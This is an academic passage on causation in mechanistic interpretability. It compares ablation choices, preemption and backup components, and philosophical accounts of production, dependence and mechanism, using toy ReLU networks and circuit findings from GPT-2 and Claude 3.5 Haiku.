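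For language models, researchers usually prefer replacement values from another input. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, replaces everything outside the circuit with its values on a matched counterfactual input, and fixes that input in advance because the choice largely defines the task. In the example network, the circuit without the releaser passes if the counterfactual input has the driver off and the releaser on, because the suppressor is then set to 0. The circuit fails if the input has the driver on and the releaser off, because the suppressor is then set to 1.

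Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, show that the choice of replacement signal matters in pretrained models. Replaced signals make the remaining parts of a circuit compute under conditions that the intact model may never create, which they call context distortion. For 14 tasks, they built pairs of circuits of equal size and scored each circuit with everything outside it replaced. They then compared the scores with how often each circuit gave acceptable answers on new prompts (on most tasks, the same answers as the full model). In a task about completing a year that must be later than an earlier one, the circuit that did worse on new prompts got the better score in 4.4% of pairs when the replacements came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros.

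Zeros sometimes do better than averages, however. In the task with Mary and John, they compared Wang and colleagues' published circuit with altered versions of it. Averages led to the wrong preference in 33.9% of these comparisons and zeros in 3.9%.

Geng and colleagues measured the answers on new prompts with replacements from other prompts, so scores based on zeros or averages may look worse partly because they use a different kind of replacement. But wrong preferences occurred in all 14 tasks even when the scores and the answers were both measured with replacements from other prompts. Restoring selected signals from the intact model also reversed 96 of the 100 persistent cases they chose for this test, which is good evidence that the altered conditions were part of the cause.

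### Describing the test

If a researcher freezes the suppressor at 0 and then ablates the releaser, the output stays at 1. Ablating the driver under the same conditions brings the output down to 0. This test separates the driver from the releaser in the way Hall's production does, as does cutting the suppressor's connection to the output. If the suppressor is free to respond, ablating the releaser also brings the output down to 0. Both ways of ablating the releaser answer reasonable questions, but someone who reads only that "ablating the releaser" did or did not matter cannot tell whether the suppressor was frozen.

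A report of a result like this should therefore state three things: the method, the value that replaced each activation, and whether later parts such as the suppressor were recomputed or frozen. For the example network at k = 2, two adequate reports would be:

- "We set the releaser to 0 and recomputed every later unit. The output fell from 1 to 0."
- "We set the releaser to 0 and kept the suppressor at its original value of 0. The output stayed at 1."

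Both are true of the same releaser on the same input. For a gradient, the corresponding details are the point where the researcher took it and, if it is an average, the baseline. For an attribution graph, they are which inactive features the researcher looked for and on which pair of prompts.

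## When a second part would have released the output anyway

In the example network, whether ablating the releaser matters depends on whether the researcher freezes the suppressor. When a network has a backup, the same question arises about the backup too. Suppose the network has a second releaser, c2, which comes on only if the first is silent:

- backup releaser: c2 = ReLU(1 − c)
- suppressor: s = ReLU(1 − 2c − 2·c2)

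The driver, the relay and the output unit stay as they were, and the driver is always on.

| Run | c | c2 | total into s | s | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| First releaser off, backup recomputed | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| First releaser off, backup held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output no longer depends on the first releaser, because switching it off brings on the backup. Weakening it has no effect either, since c and c2 add up to 1 for any c between 0 and 1, and the suppressor's total stays at −1. The first releaser didn't produce the output, because it only silenced the suppressor. So it has neither of Hall's two relations to the output. Yet it did silence the suppressor in the first run, since c2 was at 0.

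Philosophers call this kind of arrangement preemption. Collins's *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption* distinguishes early preemption, in which the actual cause cuts off the backup before the effect occurs, from late preemption, in which only the effect cuts off the backup. Here the preemption is early, because c stops c2 from starting.

### Two escorts, two catchers and a wall

The second escort in Hall's bombing story, who would have shot Enemy down if Billy hadn't, is a backup of the same kind. The bombing no longer depends on Billy's shot, but Hall is still somewhat inclined to call Billy partly responsible, since the second escort did nothing. If a Shield of Invulnerability around the bomber replaces the second escort, the bombing would again have succeeded without Billy, but now it is very hard to give him any credit.

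Cases of prevention without a bombing divide people in the same way. In an example from Michael McDermott, a fielder catches a ball flying towards a window that is behind a high, thick brick wall. Hall thinks the fielder did not prevent the window from breaking, but says that judgments tend to reverse if a second catcher replaces the wall.

In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2004) finds the wall case less clear. One can reason that the fielder and the wall, between them, saved the window, and since the ball never reached the wall, the fielder must have saved it. One can also reason that the window was safe whatever the fielder did. Lewis adopts John Collins's suggestion that people waver depending on how far-fetched they find the idea of the ball getting past the wall. He considers both answers legitimate, because speakers can choose whether to take such remote possibilities seriously. The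 same applies to the second escort, who might have missed.

By this standard, c2 counts as a wall, since it exactly makes up for any weakening of c. A backup in a trained network would probably be less reliable, and a researcher could count how often it comes on when the first releaser is off. But it is hard to see why the reliability of a part that did nothing in this run should decide whether c released the output.

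### Taylor's objection to having two relations

Hall tentatively suggests that people who credit Billy are holding fixed the fact that the second escort doesn't fire. If neither Billy nor the second escort had fired, the bombing would have failed. In the Shield case, it is unclear what one could hold fixed. Hall is not sure his suggestion works and lists the problem as unresolved. He cannot use Lewis's older remedy, a chain of dependences, because he denies that dependence is transitive.

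Taylor uses this case to object to Hall's account. Hall uses production to handle preemption and dependence to handle double prevention, but this case involves both preemption and double prevention. Production can't help, since absences lie between Billy and the bombing, so Hall has to repair dependence. But the repair also works for ordinary preemption. For example, if Suzy had not thrown her rock, and Billy had still held back, the window would not have broken.

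In a late version, both escorts fire and Billy's bullets arrive first. Holding the second escort's actions fixed doesn't help here, because he did fire. Taylor therefore considers what would have happened with no backup at all, following a definition that Collins proposed and later gave up because of other cases. The same approach handles the case of two rocks thrown at one target. Taylor concludes that if dependence can do all this, Hall doesn't need production.

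This weakens Hall's case, since preemption was a main reason for introducing production. But the repaired dependence still relates the driver and the releaser to the output in the same way, and Hall's other reason for introducing production was to distinguish them. Hall also uses production to explain what makes something persist. If an electron's presence at one moment only prevented something that would have prevented an electron's presence later, the two would not be stages of the same electron.

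Unrepaired dependence is still useful, and Hall argues that it is what matters in decisions. If a team is certain to win without a certain player, and that player only wants the team to win, they should stay on the bench, even though they can help produce the win only by playing. Similarly, someone deciding whether to delete c from the network needs to know that the output will survive, and the repaired test would mislead them.

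### Holding the backup at its actual value

Hitchcock illustrates the repair with a poisoning. Assassin poisons Victim's coffee, and Backup would have poisoned it if Assassin had not. To test whether Assassin caused the death, one holds fixed that Backup did not act and asks whether Victim would have died without Assassin's poison.

Joseph Halpern's definition of 2015, a modified version of one he developed with Judea Pearl, makes this general. It applies to systems of structural equations, which specify how each variable gets its value from others, as a network's formulas do. As Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, state it, a set of variables X with certain values is an actual cause of an outcome if:

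1. X actually has those values, and the outcome occurs.
2. There is a set W of other variables such that, if X had different values while W kept its actual values, the outcome would not occur.
3. No smaller part of X satisfies the first two conditions.

In the network with the backup, let X be c and W be c2. Changing c to 0 while holding c2 at 0 makes the suppressor 1 and the output 0, as in the last row of the table above. Since c is a single variable, there is no smaller set to check, so c is an actual cause. The driver and the relay are also causes, with W empty. The backup's being off is not a cause, because turning c2 on would not change the output, whichever variables were held fixed.

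If c2 were an independent input and both releasers were on, the suppressor's total would be −3, and switching off either releaser would leave it at −1. Holding the other at its actual value of 1 doesn't make the output depend on either one. On Halpern's definition, neither releaser is then a cause, although the pair is. Likewise, neither of two marksmen who fire fatal shots at the same moment would be a cause of the death, which is odd.

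The unit t is a harder case. It excites both the releaser and the helper u that drives the suppressor, so the output is 1 whether t is on or off. If t goes off while u keeps its actual value of 1, the releaser falls to 0, the suppressor rises to 1 and the output falls to 0. The definition therefore makes t a cause of the output, even though t only removed a threat that it had created. Hitchcock reports a similar example, in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in Victim's coffee and a friend then adds poison only because the antidote is there. Many people deny that the antidote caused Victim to survive, though some disagree.

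Hitchcock applies the plain counterfactual test only in some networks. A variable's default value is the one to expect if nothing intervenes. Roughly, a network connecting a cause to an effect is self-contained if its variables all stay at their defaults when the cause does. Hitchcock proposes that in such a network an event is a cause if and only if the effect depends on it. If every unit's default is 0, the units leading from t to the suppressor are self-contained, and the suppressor is silent with or without t, so t did not cause its silence. The units leading from c to the suppressor are not self-contained, because c2 comes on when c is off. The plain test does not apply there, and one can hold the backup fixed.

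This distinguishes c from t only under certain defaults. If c2 is normally on and the suppressor is normally silent, the units leading from c become self-contained, and c is no longer a cause. Choosing these defaults means treating the backup as a fixed background condition, like a wall.

Freezing also fails to distinguish a second catcher from a wall. Let the network have a single releaser again, and add a unit w that cancels whatever the suppressor does:

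- wall: w = ReLU(s)
- output: y = ReLU(d − s + w)

The output is 1 with or without the releaser. If we freeze w at 0, however, switching off the releaser changes the output to 0, so the releaser is a cause on Halpern's definition. Hall could not say what to hold fixed in the Shield case, but in a network we can freeze w as easily as c2. Hitchcock would leave a backup out of the model if its failure is too remote to consider, and the releaser would then not be a cause. The choice of variables would therefore determine whether the releaser counts as a cause.

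### Definitions that keep some production

Mueller is inclined to follow Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens in holding that causation is only sometimes transitive. Beckers and Vennekens treat dependence as sufficient for causation and production as necessary. Their notion of production allows absences as links, so c produces the suppressor's inactivity and, through it, the output. They also require that the absence of the cause would not also have produced the effect. But if c had been off, its absence would have activated c2, which would have released the output. By this condition c is not a cause, and neither is t. Taken at face value, the condition also excludes Assassin, whose inaction would have led Backup to poison the coffee, though most people would call Assassin a cause.

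Mueller mentions work by Holger Andreas and Mario Günther as progress among theories that do not start from counterfactuals. An analysis of this type first removes information from the causal model until the model leaves open whether the effect occurs. Roughly, c is a cause if adding c back then settles that the effect occurs, and adding c's absence would not have settled it in a similar way.

In the network with the backup, knowing that the driver is on is enough to conclude that the output is 1. We have to forget the driver to leave the output open, and adding c then does not determine it, so c is not a cause. But c becomes a cause if we treat the backup's bias as a separate event, b, so that c2 = ReLU(b − c). We can then forget b and keep the driver. This leaves the output open, because the suppressor would be active if b and c were both absent, and adding c determines the output. However,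 c is not the same type of cause as t, because t does not count as a cause.

Mueller doubts that such theories could distinguish causes from strong correlations in practice. This seems less of a problem for a neural network, because the researcher already has its equations.

Gallow's account, which requires an unbroken sequence of departures from defaults, can also separate the two. As in the example network, c is a producer if the suppressor's default is 1 but not if it is 0. In the network with t, the suppressor has no bias, so its default is 0 and its silence breaks the sequence.

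| Test | Is c a cause, with c2 idle? | Is t a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | no | no |
| Hall's production | no | no |
| Lewis's chain of dependences | yes, if c's signal to the suppressor is an event | yes |
| Halpern's modified definition | yes | yes |
| Beckers and Vennekens | no | no |
| Removing information | yes, if the backup's bias is an event | no |
| Gallow's production | yes, if the suppressor's default is 1 | no |

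The chain in the third row works because the backup, c2, takes its input directly from c. If only the signal from c to the suppressor had been missing, c would still have kept c2 off, and the suppressor would have come on. A researcher can test this by cutting only the connection from c to the suppressor.

### Backups in language models

Real models have backups. When Wang and colleagues removed the Name Mover Heads from GPT-2 small in 2022, other heads took over copying the name, and the difference between the model's scores for the two candidate names fell by only about 5%. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported that removing one attention layer of a language model often made a later layer compensate, which they called the Hydra effect. It appeared even in models trained without dropout, which switches units off at random during training and might be expected to produce backups.

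In 2024, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda removed single heads in models of several families and sizes while the models processed ordinary training text. They found that self-repair, in which the rest of the model compensates for the missing head, was widespread but imperfect, varied a lot between prompts and sometimes overshot. Part of it came from the normalisation before the final scores. Removing a head can shrink the vector that the model normalises, so the model scales up whatever remains without any backup component being involved.

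When a backup only partly repairs the output, ablation makes the original component look weak. Suppose c2's connection to the suppressor has a weight of −0.7. Switching off c then leaves the suppressor at 0.3 and the output at 0.7, a drop of 0.3. With c2 frozen, the drop is 1.

Most of these backups stand in for parts that contribute to the output directly, so they resemble Billy with his spare rock more than the second escort. There is reason to expect redundancy among releasers too. Mueller points out that several causes of one effect in a neural network usually add up, so each makes a measurable difference. But once a suppressor with a threshold is silenced, inhibiting it further has no effect. If two releasers are each strong enough to silence it, ablating either one alone will show no effect, even if neither is a backup for the other.

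Something like this may happen in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the features for Michael Jordan inhibit the "can't answer" features both directly and through the "known answer" features. Setting only one route to zero might not bring back the refusal, though nobody has reported that test.

### Causes that single ablations miss

Mueller argues that the standard methods systematically miss redundant causes. If two neurons can each activate a third on their own, removing just one changes little, so a search that tests one component at a time finds neither. Some kinds of information may be more redundant than others, in which case these omissions would bias the results. When Mueller wrote in 2024, nobody had shown this kind of simultaneous redundancy in a large language model, and the known cases of preemption were backup heads and the Hydra effect.

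Mueller says that in cases of preemption, ablation finds the active cause but misses the backup, which appears only once the active cause is ablated. That is true if the backup only partly makes up for the ablation or if the researcher freezes later components. Neither condition holds in the network with c2, so ablating c does not change the output.

Mueller's main practical advice is to intervene in both directions, ablating components that are active and injecting high activations into components that are not. In this network, that still misses both releasers, because the output is 1 whenever the driver is on, and adding or removing c or c2 alone doesn't change it. Injecting activation into the suppressor does lower the output to 0. The researcher then knows that something is keeping the suppressor silent, and can see from the suppressor's incoming connections that c is contributing −2.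 Mueller also recommends keeping some components that affect other components but not the output, which would allow this step from the suppressor back to c.

The alternative is to intervene on several components at once. Mueller suggests a greedy search, since there are too many combinations to test them all. Even testing only pairs takes a lot of compute. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs. A backup component is inactive in the original run, so a search of Haiku's features would have to pair each of the roughly 235 active features with every inactive one, or about 7 billion pairs for one token.

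### Computing actual causes in neural networks

Two papers from 2026 compute causes of this kind for neural networks. Neither looks for causes among a network's internal units.

Strobel and colleagues apply Halpern's definition to a network's inputs. In their running example, a network uses five yes-or-no facts, such as high income and negative cashflow, to predict whether someone will default on a loan. A set of logical equations describes how the facts influence one another. The method looks for the smallest sets of facts that caused a given prediction.

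For each set, every other fact can be held at its actual value or left to follow its equation. The method leaves many of these choices open and calculates bounds on the network's output. If every output within the bounds gives the original prediction, the method discards all of those choices together. If every output within the bounds gives a different prediction, it has found a cause. Otherwise, it fixes one more choice and recalculates the bounds.

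Each of 28 facts can be a candidate cause, held fixed, or left free, which gives 3²⁸, or about 2.3 × 10¹³, combinations. The method solved cases of that size within 180 seconds each, and it solved two thirds of the cases with 30 facts. More than one minimal cause existed in 68.7% of cases. In a case study on the US food assistance programme SNAP, ignoring the links between the facts more than doubled the median number of reported causes, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious.

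The same count for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small would be 3¹⁴⁴, which is more than 10⁶⁸. Each head's value is also continuous, so "a different value" could mean any of infinitely many values.

Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, give up the exhaustive search. They describe a bank that checks only male applicants' credit and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected. Changing only her gender would not have got her the loan, because she would have failed the credit check. Changing only her credit would not have helped either. But if we hold fixed the fact that she never failed a credit check, changing her gender gets her the loan, so her gender was the cause.

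Halpern's definition requires only that holding some set of variables fixed reveals such a dependence. Urbaniak and colleagues sample many sets and score each candidate cause by how much of the sample reveals the dependence. Their method agreed with the usual verdicts in all ten checks on a small synthetic model that included preemption and overdetermination. It remained usable at sizes where exact enumeration exceeded its 60-minute limit, and they also applied it to a deployed property valuation model trained on millions of data points. The method needs a probabilistic causal model from which it can sample counterfactual outcomes. That model may contain neural networks, but the candidate causes are the causal model's variables.

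A simplified version of the score can be calculated for the network with the backup, which has four units besides c and the output: the driver, the relay, c2 and the suppressor. Of the 16 sets of these units that one could hold fixed, the output depends on c in the four that include c2 and leave out the suppressor, so c scores 1/4 if every set has equal weight. The driver scores 1/2, since only holding the relay fixed hides its effect. Without the backup, c would also score 1/2, so its lower score is due to the backup rather than to how it acts on the output. The unit t scores 1/8 in its own network, which is lower than c but still above zero. Urbaniak and colleagues let the analyst choose the weights, and giving more weight to sets that hold c2 fixed would raise c's score without changing the network.

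## What interpretability researchers commit to when they speak of mechanisms

Interpretability researchers claim to have found mechanisms, and rarely claim to have found an output's actual cause under any of these definitions. Philosophers of science have argued about the word "mechanism" since the 1990s, and they too disagree about cases like the releaser.

### Activities that produce change

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) draws on explanations in neurobiology and molecular biology to give one of the most cited definitions. It defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". Entities are things such as neurons, receptors and DNA bases. Activities are what these things do, and they bring about change. At a synapse, for example, one neuron releases molecules that drift across a narrow gap, bind to receptors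 on the next neuron and change its voltage.

On this view, "cause" is an abstract word that scientists fill in with a more specific verb such as push, scrape or burn. A complete description also has "productive continuity". In a diagram where A leads to B and B leads to C, each arrow stands for an activity, and if nobody can specify that activity, the explanation has a gap.

The releaser only partly fits this definition. It inhibits the suppressor, and "inhibits" is as acceptable a verb as "pushes". But a silent suppressor does nothing to the output, so no verb describes the step from suppressor to output. On a strict reading of the definition, there is a gap between the releaser and the output but none between the driver and the output.

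Machamer and colleagues probably would not want this result. They write that what penicillin does, rather than penicillin itself, makes pneumonia disappear. Penicillin stops bacteria from building sound cell walls, and the disease clears up because the bacteria sustaining it have died. Machamer and colleagues also say that sodium channels "gate" the sodium current in a neuron, and a gate lets through a flow that something else drives. So their account seems to need release, but their definition gives no rule for it. The omission may be deliberate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, philosophers in this tradition have mostly avoided necessary and sufficient conditions and tried to describe how scientists use the term "mechanism".

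Glennan's *Productivity, relevance and natural selection* is clearer because it separates two causal relations. Productivity links events through continuous causal processes. Relevance links facts of many kinds to the events that counterfactually depend on them. This is close to Hall's distinction, with the advantage that facts can be relevant, so it doesn't matter whether the suppressor's silence is an event. The releaser is relevant to the output, and the driver is both relevant and productive.

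Glennan argues that production in natural selection happens when individual organisms live, reproduce and die, while some properties of whole populations are only causally relevant to how traits spread. Millstein (2013), in *Natural Selection and Causal Productivity*, does not challenge this distinction between production and relevance, but argues that selection is also productive at the population level. Interpretability researchers could disagree in the same way, since one may describe single units and another a whole layer.

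### Interventions in place of activities

Woodward's *What Is a Mechanism?* (2002) argues that the word "productive" itself needs explaining, and that a list of activities doesn't explain it. It proposes that a relationship between X and Y is productive if it continues to hold under at least some interventions on X, where an intervention is a change to X that affects Y, if at all, only through X. Barometer readings go with storms because air pressure affects both, but the relationship isn't productive, because setting the barometer at random wouldn't change the weather. The friction on a block sliding down a slope grows in proportion to the force pressing the block against the slope. This relationship is productive because pressing harder increases the friction over some range of forces, even though greasing the slope or applying an enormous force would change the relationship.

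The test case is the switch for digesting lactose in E. coli, where lactose triggers enzyme production by disabling a repressor. No energy passes from the lactose to the enzymes. Woodward grants that each step may match an activity that molecular biologists recognise, but thinks the overall relationship between lactose and enzymes matches none of them. He also holds that causation is not transitive, so the overall relationship can't be shown to be causal just by showing that each step is.

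The overall relationship does hold under interventions, since adding or removing lactose changes whether the cell makes the enzymes. Lactose is therefore productive on this definition, and so is the releaser. While the driver is on, moving the releaser from 0 to 0.5 moves the output from 0 to 1. Moving it beyond 0.5 has no further effect, but this is no objection, because the relationship need only hold over some range of interventions. Woodward's sense of "production" therefore includes the releaser, while Hall's excludes it. A researcher who writes that some components "produce" a behaviour leaves open which sense is meant.

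Woodward adds a condition called modularity, which requires that we can in principle change how one part behaves without changing how the others behave. If we can't, the proposed division into parts is probably wrong. Single units in a neural network easily meet this condition, because a researcher can rewrite the suppressor's formula and leave the relay's alone. Features meet it less easily, since several of them share the same units.

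Craver, one of the three philosophers who defined mechanisms in terms of activities, also adopted Woodward's interventionist account of causes in a 2007 book on explanation in neuroscience. The book proposes a two-way test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism. Changing the part should change what the whole does, and activating the whole should change the part. Disinhibition, in which one neuron silences a second that was inhibiting a third, can pass both halves of the test. The "known answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku probably pass too, since a question about a famous person activates them and a large enough change to them changes the reply.

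Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, combine the two traditions. They describe mechanisms as organised entities and activities, but take their notion of cause from Woodward, for whom X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while every other variable stays fixed. In the example network, the driver and the releaser are not direct causes of the output, because freezing the relay blocks the driver's effect and freezing the suppressor blocks the releaser's. The relay and the suppressor are direct causes, and the suppressor is one even when it is silent, since raising it from 0 to 1 would switch the output off. Their account therefore includes an inactive part in the mechanism, although it describes mechanisms in terms of activities.

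### Definitions within interpretability

In *Mechanistic?*, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of "mechanistic interpretability". The narrowest covers only research that finds causal mechanisms leading from a network's input to its output through its intermediate activations. A broader technical use covers any study of a network's internals. The other two are cultural and refer either to the work of one community, which grew up around AI safety, or to the whole field of interpretability. Chris Olah coined the term to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier and which researchers had begun to distrust. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that current work under the label rarely refers to causality. Some researchers who call their work mechanistic are therefore making no causal claim and don't commit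 themselves to any notion of causation.

When the authors do use "mechanism" in its causal sense, they mean a function that turns the values of some variables into the values of others. The suppressor's formula, s = ReLU(1 − 2c), is a mechanism in this sense, and so is the formula for the output. A negative weight is as much a part of such a function as a positive one.

Mueller and colleagues define a mechanism as a causal chain from a cause to an effect, and they would like the field to adopt this definition. The algorithm that researchers hope to recover is then essentially a complete causal graph that explains how the model will behave on new inputs. The releaser belongs to such a chain through its effect on the suppressor. The unit t also belongs to one, although it makes no difference to the output because it excites both the releaser and the suppressor. But Mueller and colleagues' measure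 of a component's effect gives t a score of zero, so anyone who uses that score to decide what belongs in a mechanism is using a narrower notion than their definition.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) adopt the philosophers' language almost unchanged, defining a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised to produce or maintain a phenomenon. However, one of the main benefits they see in describing mechanisms is interventionist, since knowing the parts shows how to change or control the behaviour. They also reject the hope of finding one true way to divide up a network. A neuron's firing is a single activity at one level and a mechanism of ion channels at the level below, and both descriptions are equally mechanistic. They think researchers should judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction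 and intervention.

Merging the suppressor into the output unit turns the releaser into a producer in Hall's sense, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants to use "produce" that way. No way of merging the units in between changes whether the output depends on the releaser.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a stricter definition with four conditions. The explanation must concern the model itself and not the software around it, refer to things that exist in the model, be open to refutation, and be "causal-mechanistic". To meet the last condition, it must trace the causal processes that produce the phenomenon from cause to effect without unexplained gaps.

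That sounds like production, and they cite Salmon for it. But they also cite Lewis and Woodward, and the three disagree about the releaser. Salmon's conserved-quantity account excludes it, while Lewis and Woodward would include it. To decide whether a network uses a piece of information, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose removing the information from the activations and checking whether performance falls. This tests for dependence, and the releaser passes the test.

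They also ask that an explanation match more than the model's outputs. An explanation is faithful over a set of inputs to the extent that the intermediate activations it predicts match the model's at each layer. This is a better test, but its result still depends on the choice of inputs. Suppose one explanation attributes the suppressor's inactivity to the releaser, and another attributes it to the suppressor having no bias and never activating. If the releaser is on for every input in the set, both explanations predict a suppressor activation of 0 and match the model perfectly. Showing that only one is right requires an input with the releaser off, or an intervention.

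### Interchange interventions

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a more exact account of what it means for a simple algorithm to describe a complicated network. On this account, a causal explanation of a model's behaviour highlights the details that make a counterfactual difference to that behaviour. The paper treats a neural network as a system of equations, of the kind Halpern's definition uses, with a variable for every activation. The researcher's proposed algorithm is another such system, with only a few variables.

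The researcher first proposes an alignment, which pairs each variable of the algorithm with a group of activations. Any alignment can be built from three operations: ignoring some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if corresponding interventions on the two always have corresponding results.

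Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task about four shapes arranged in two pairs. The answer is True if both pairs match or if neither does, and False otherwise. A natural algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second, and compares the two results. Suppose a researcher suspects that a certain group of units holds the result for the second pair. An interchange intervention tests the idea as follows:

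1. Run the network on a "base" input: triangle, triangle, triangle, square. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is False.
2. Run it on a "source" input: square, triangle, square, square. Only the second pair matches, so the answer is again False.
3. Run the base input once more, but give the chosen units the activations they had on the source input.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. It now has two matching pairs, so its answer is True, and the network should agree.

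Neither input gives True by itself, so the network's passing would be hard to explain if the units didn't hold what the researcher thinks they hold. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. The method is in effect activation patching with a prediction worked out in advance.

The method interprets only activations that some input actually produces, because the researcher cannot say what any other value represents. Setting Haiku's "known answer" features to −20 times their ordinary strength therefore has no counterpart in an algorithm about known and unknown names. The method can interpret Che and Li's swaps, which copied values from questions about known entities into questions about unknown ones.

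### "Name known, so answer"

A simple algorithm for the familiar-name behaviour would be that the model answers if it knows the name and has something to say. Suppose that a unit c is 1 when the name is known and 0 otherwise, and that the driver and its relay d are 1 when the model has something to say. At least two networks fit this algorithm:

- releasing network: s = ReLU(1 − 2c), y = ReLU(d − s)
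- exciting network: m = ReLU(c), y = ReLU(d + m − 1)

The example network is the releasing network. In the exciting network, a known name adds to the output's total through a middle unit m. The output needs contributions from both d and m to overcome its bias of −1. On Hall's analysis, c helps produce the output in the exciting network but not in the releasing one.

With four possible inputs, there are 16 ways to choose a base and a source. In both networks, copying c from source to base gives the output the algorithm predicts in all 16 cases. The algorithm is true of both networks because it leaves out the middle unit, which is where they differ. A researcher who stops here does not know whether recognising a name supplies part of the answer or lifts a block on it.

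A more detailed algorithm includes the block. The refusal is on by default, a known name turns it off, and the model answers if it has something to say and the refusal is off. The obvious test is to silence the middle unit, which should remove the refusal. The driver is on in every row.

| Run | Releasing network | Exciting network |
|---|---|---|
| Name known | s = 0, output 1 | m = 1, output 1 |
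| Name unknown | s = 1, output 0 | m = 0, output 0 |
| Name known, middle unit held at 0 | output 1 | output 0 |
| Name unknown, middle unit held at 0 | output 1 | output 0 |

The finer algorithm predicts an answer in the last two rows, which is right for the releasing network and wrong for the exciting one.

Interchange interventions alone would miss this difference, though. Geiger and colleagues determine what a unit's values stand for by running the network and the algorithm on the same inputs and pairing the resulting values. In the exciting network, m is 0 when the name is unknown, and the algorithm has the refusal on in those cases. The procedure therefore pairs m = 0 with "refusal on", even though the unit is silent, and m = 1 with "refusal off". With those labels every swap comes out as predicted, so the finer algorithm scores 100% on the exciting network too.

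The researcher can tell the networks apart only by adding that a refusal counts as on only while its unit is active, or by testing what happens when the unit is removed. Causal abstraction does not itself treat zero differently from a variable's other values. The distinction between producing and releasing depends on treating zero differently, just as Hall's and Gallow's accounts depended on a decision about whether a silent suppressor was an absence.

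Better measures of similarity may not establish that a network implements a given algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) point out that aligning an algorithm with a network is necessary but not sufficient for this, since one algorithm can match several circuits and one circuit can match several algorithms. They try to determine whether two networks share an algorithm without specifying what that algorithm is. They make variants of each network that should preserve its algorithm, then check how well a linear transformation turns one network's activations into another's.

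They tested the method on networks that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, with six hand-written algorithms and 100 networks for each. The average score between algorithms that sort the numbers and algorithms that count them was 0.01, against 0.43 among the sorting algorithms. So the method can detect large differences in approach. It would probably not distinguish the releasing network from the exciting one, because on every input s equals 1 − m, and an almost trivial transformation turns one into the other.

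### What each commitment implies for the releaser

If researchers commit themselves only to dependence, the releaser is part of the mechanism on the same terms as the driver. This reading fits their tests, which are interventions, and Mueller and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues say openly that they are looking for what makes a difference. But it has two problems. First, if an idle backup would take over whenever the releaser failed, the output doesn't depend on the releaser, so the releaser isn't part of the mechanism even though it did all the silencing. Second, the coarse algorithm would already be a complete account of both networks, since it gets every dependence of the output on the name right. Few people who study the inside of a network would accept that, because they look inside precisely because many different algorithms can give the same answers.

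If researchers are committed to production, they should leave the releaser out of the mechanism. Their language supports this reading, since Barez and colleagues speak of what "produces" a behaviour and Wang and colleagues speak of heads that "move" names. On this reading, showing that ablating a component lowers the output is not enough to place it in the mechanism. The researcher would also have to show that the component still affects the output when any suppressor it acts on is frozen.

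Hardly anyone requires every component of a mechanism to move or produce something. Wang and colleagues included the S-Inhibition Heads in their circuit, although these work by turning attention away from the wrong name. Lindsey and colleagues made the "known answer" features central to their account of Haiku. Someone with a strict production view would have to call both decisions mistakes, or say that these components are background conditions, like the switch on a machine, even though a machine's circuit diagram includes its switch. Talk of moving and producing seems to describe the clearest cases, not a condition that every component must meet.

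If researchers commit to dependence together with the structure in between, a mechanism is a graph of the parts that make a difference, detailed enough to show how each one acts. The graph includes the releaser, marked as inhibiting the suppressor and adding nothing to the output's total, and the driver, marked as exciting the relay. The unit t is not a problem for this reading, because the graph shows two routes from t that cancel. This reading accounts best for what careful circuit studies report, including inhibitory connections. It also explains how Williams and colleagues can speak of activities that produce a phenomenon and, a sentence or two later, value mechanisms for supporting intervention.

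An ablation score doesn't establish how the releaser acts, so the researcher also has to find the suppressor, which may be silent on the input in question, and show what it does when the releaser is off. The researcher also needs a rule for when a unit counts as active, or the finer algorithm will fit the network that works by excitation as well. It is unclear how much structure is enough. Saphra and Wiegreffe mention a still narrower definition, on which an explanation must cover the complete pathway from input to output. It would rule out most early work in the field, including the discovery of induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern such as "ABABA" by looking back at what followed the last "A". That discovery explains one link in the pathway but leaves open how the model detects that the text is repeating.

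### Steering, predicting and tracing

How much structure an explanation needs probably depends on its purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say this about precision. A rough explanation may be enough for monitoring or steering a model, but a guarantee about its behaviour needs a much finer one. Hall's remarks about decision and explanation allow a similar view, that the choice between dependence and production also depends on the purpose.

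Dependence is what matters in decisions, as in Hall's case of the player who should stay on the bench, and also in steering a model. Someone who wants Haiku to decline more often needs to know what the output would be after a change, with every later part able to respond and every backup able to compensate. For this purpose, it doesn't matter that the releaser contributes nothing to the output's total.

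Hall adds that production can still matter when it is part of the outcome one wants, as it would be if the player wanted to help win the match and not merely see the team win. The question about Michael Batkin, the invented athlete, is similar. Strengthening the "known answer" features got Haiku to name a sport for him, which is a success if the aim was to get any answer. But most people want an answer that comes from something the model has learned about the person, and Haiku had learned nothing about Batkin. They care about what drives the answer as well as what releases it, though the link between their intervention and the result is still one of dependence.

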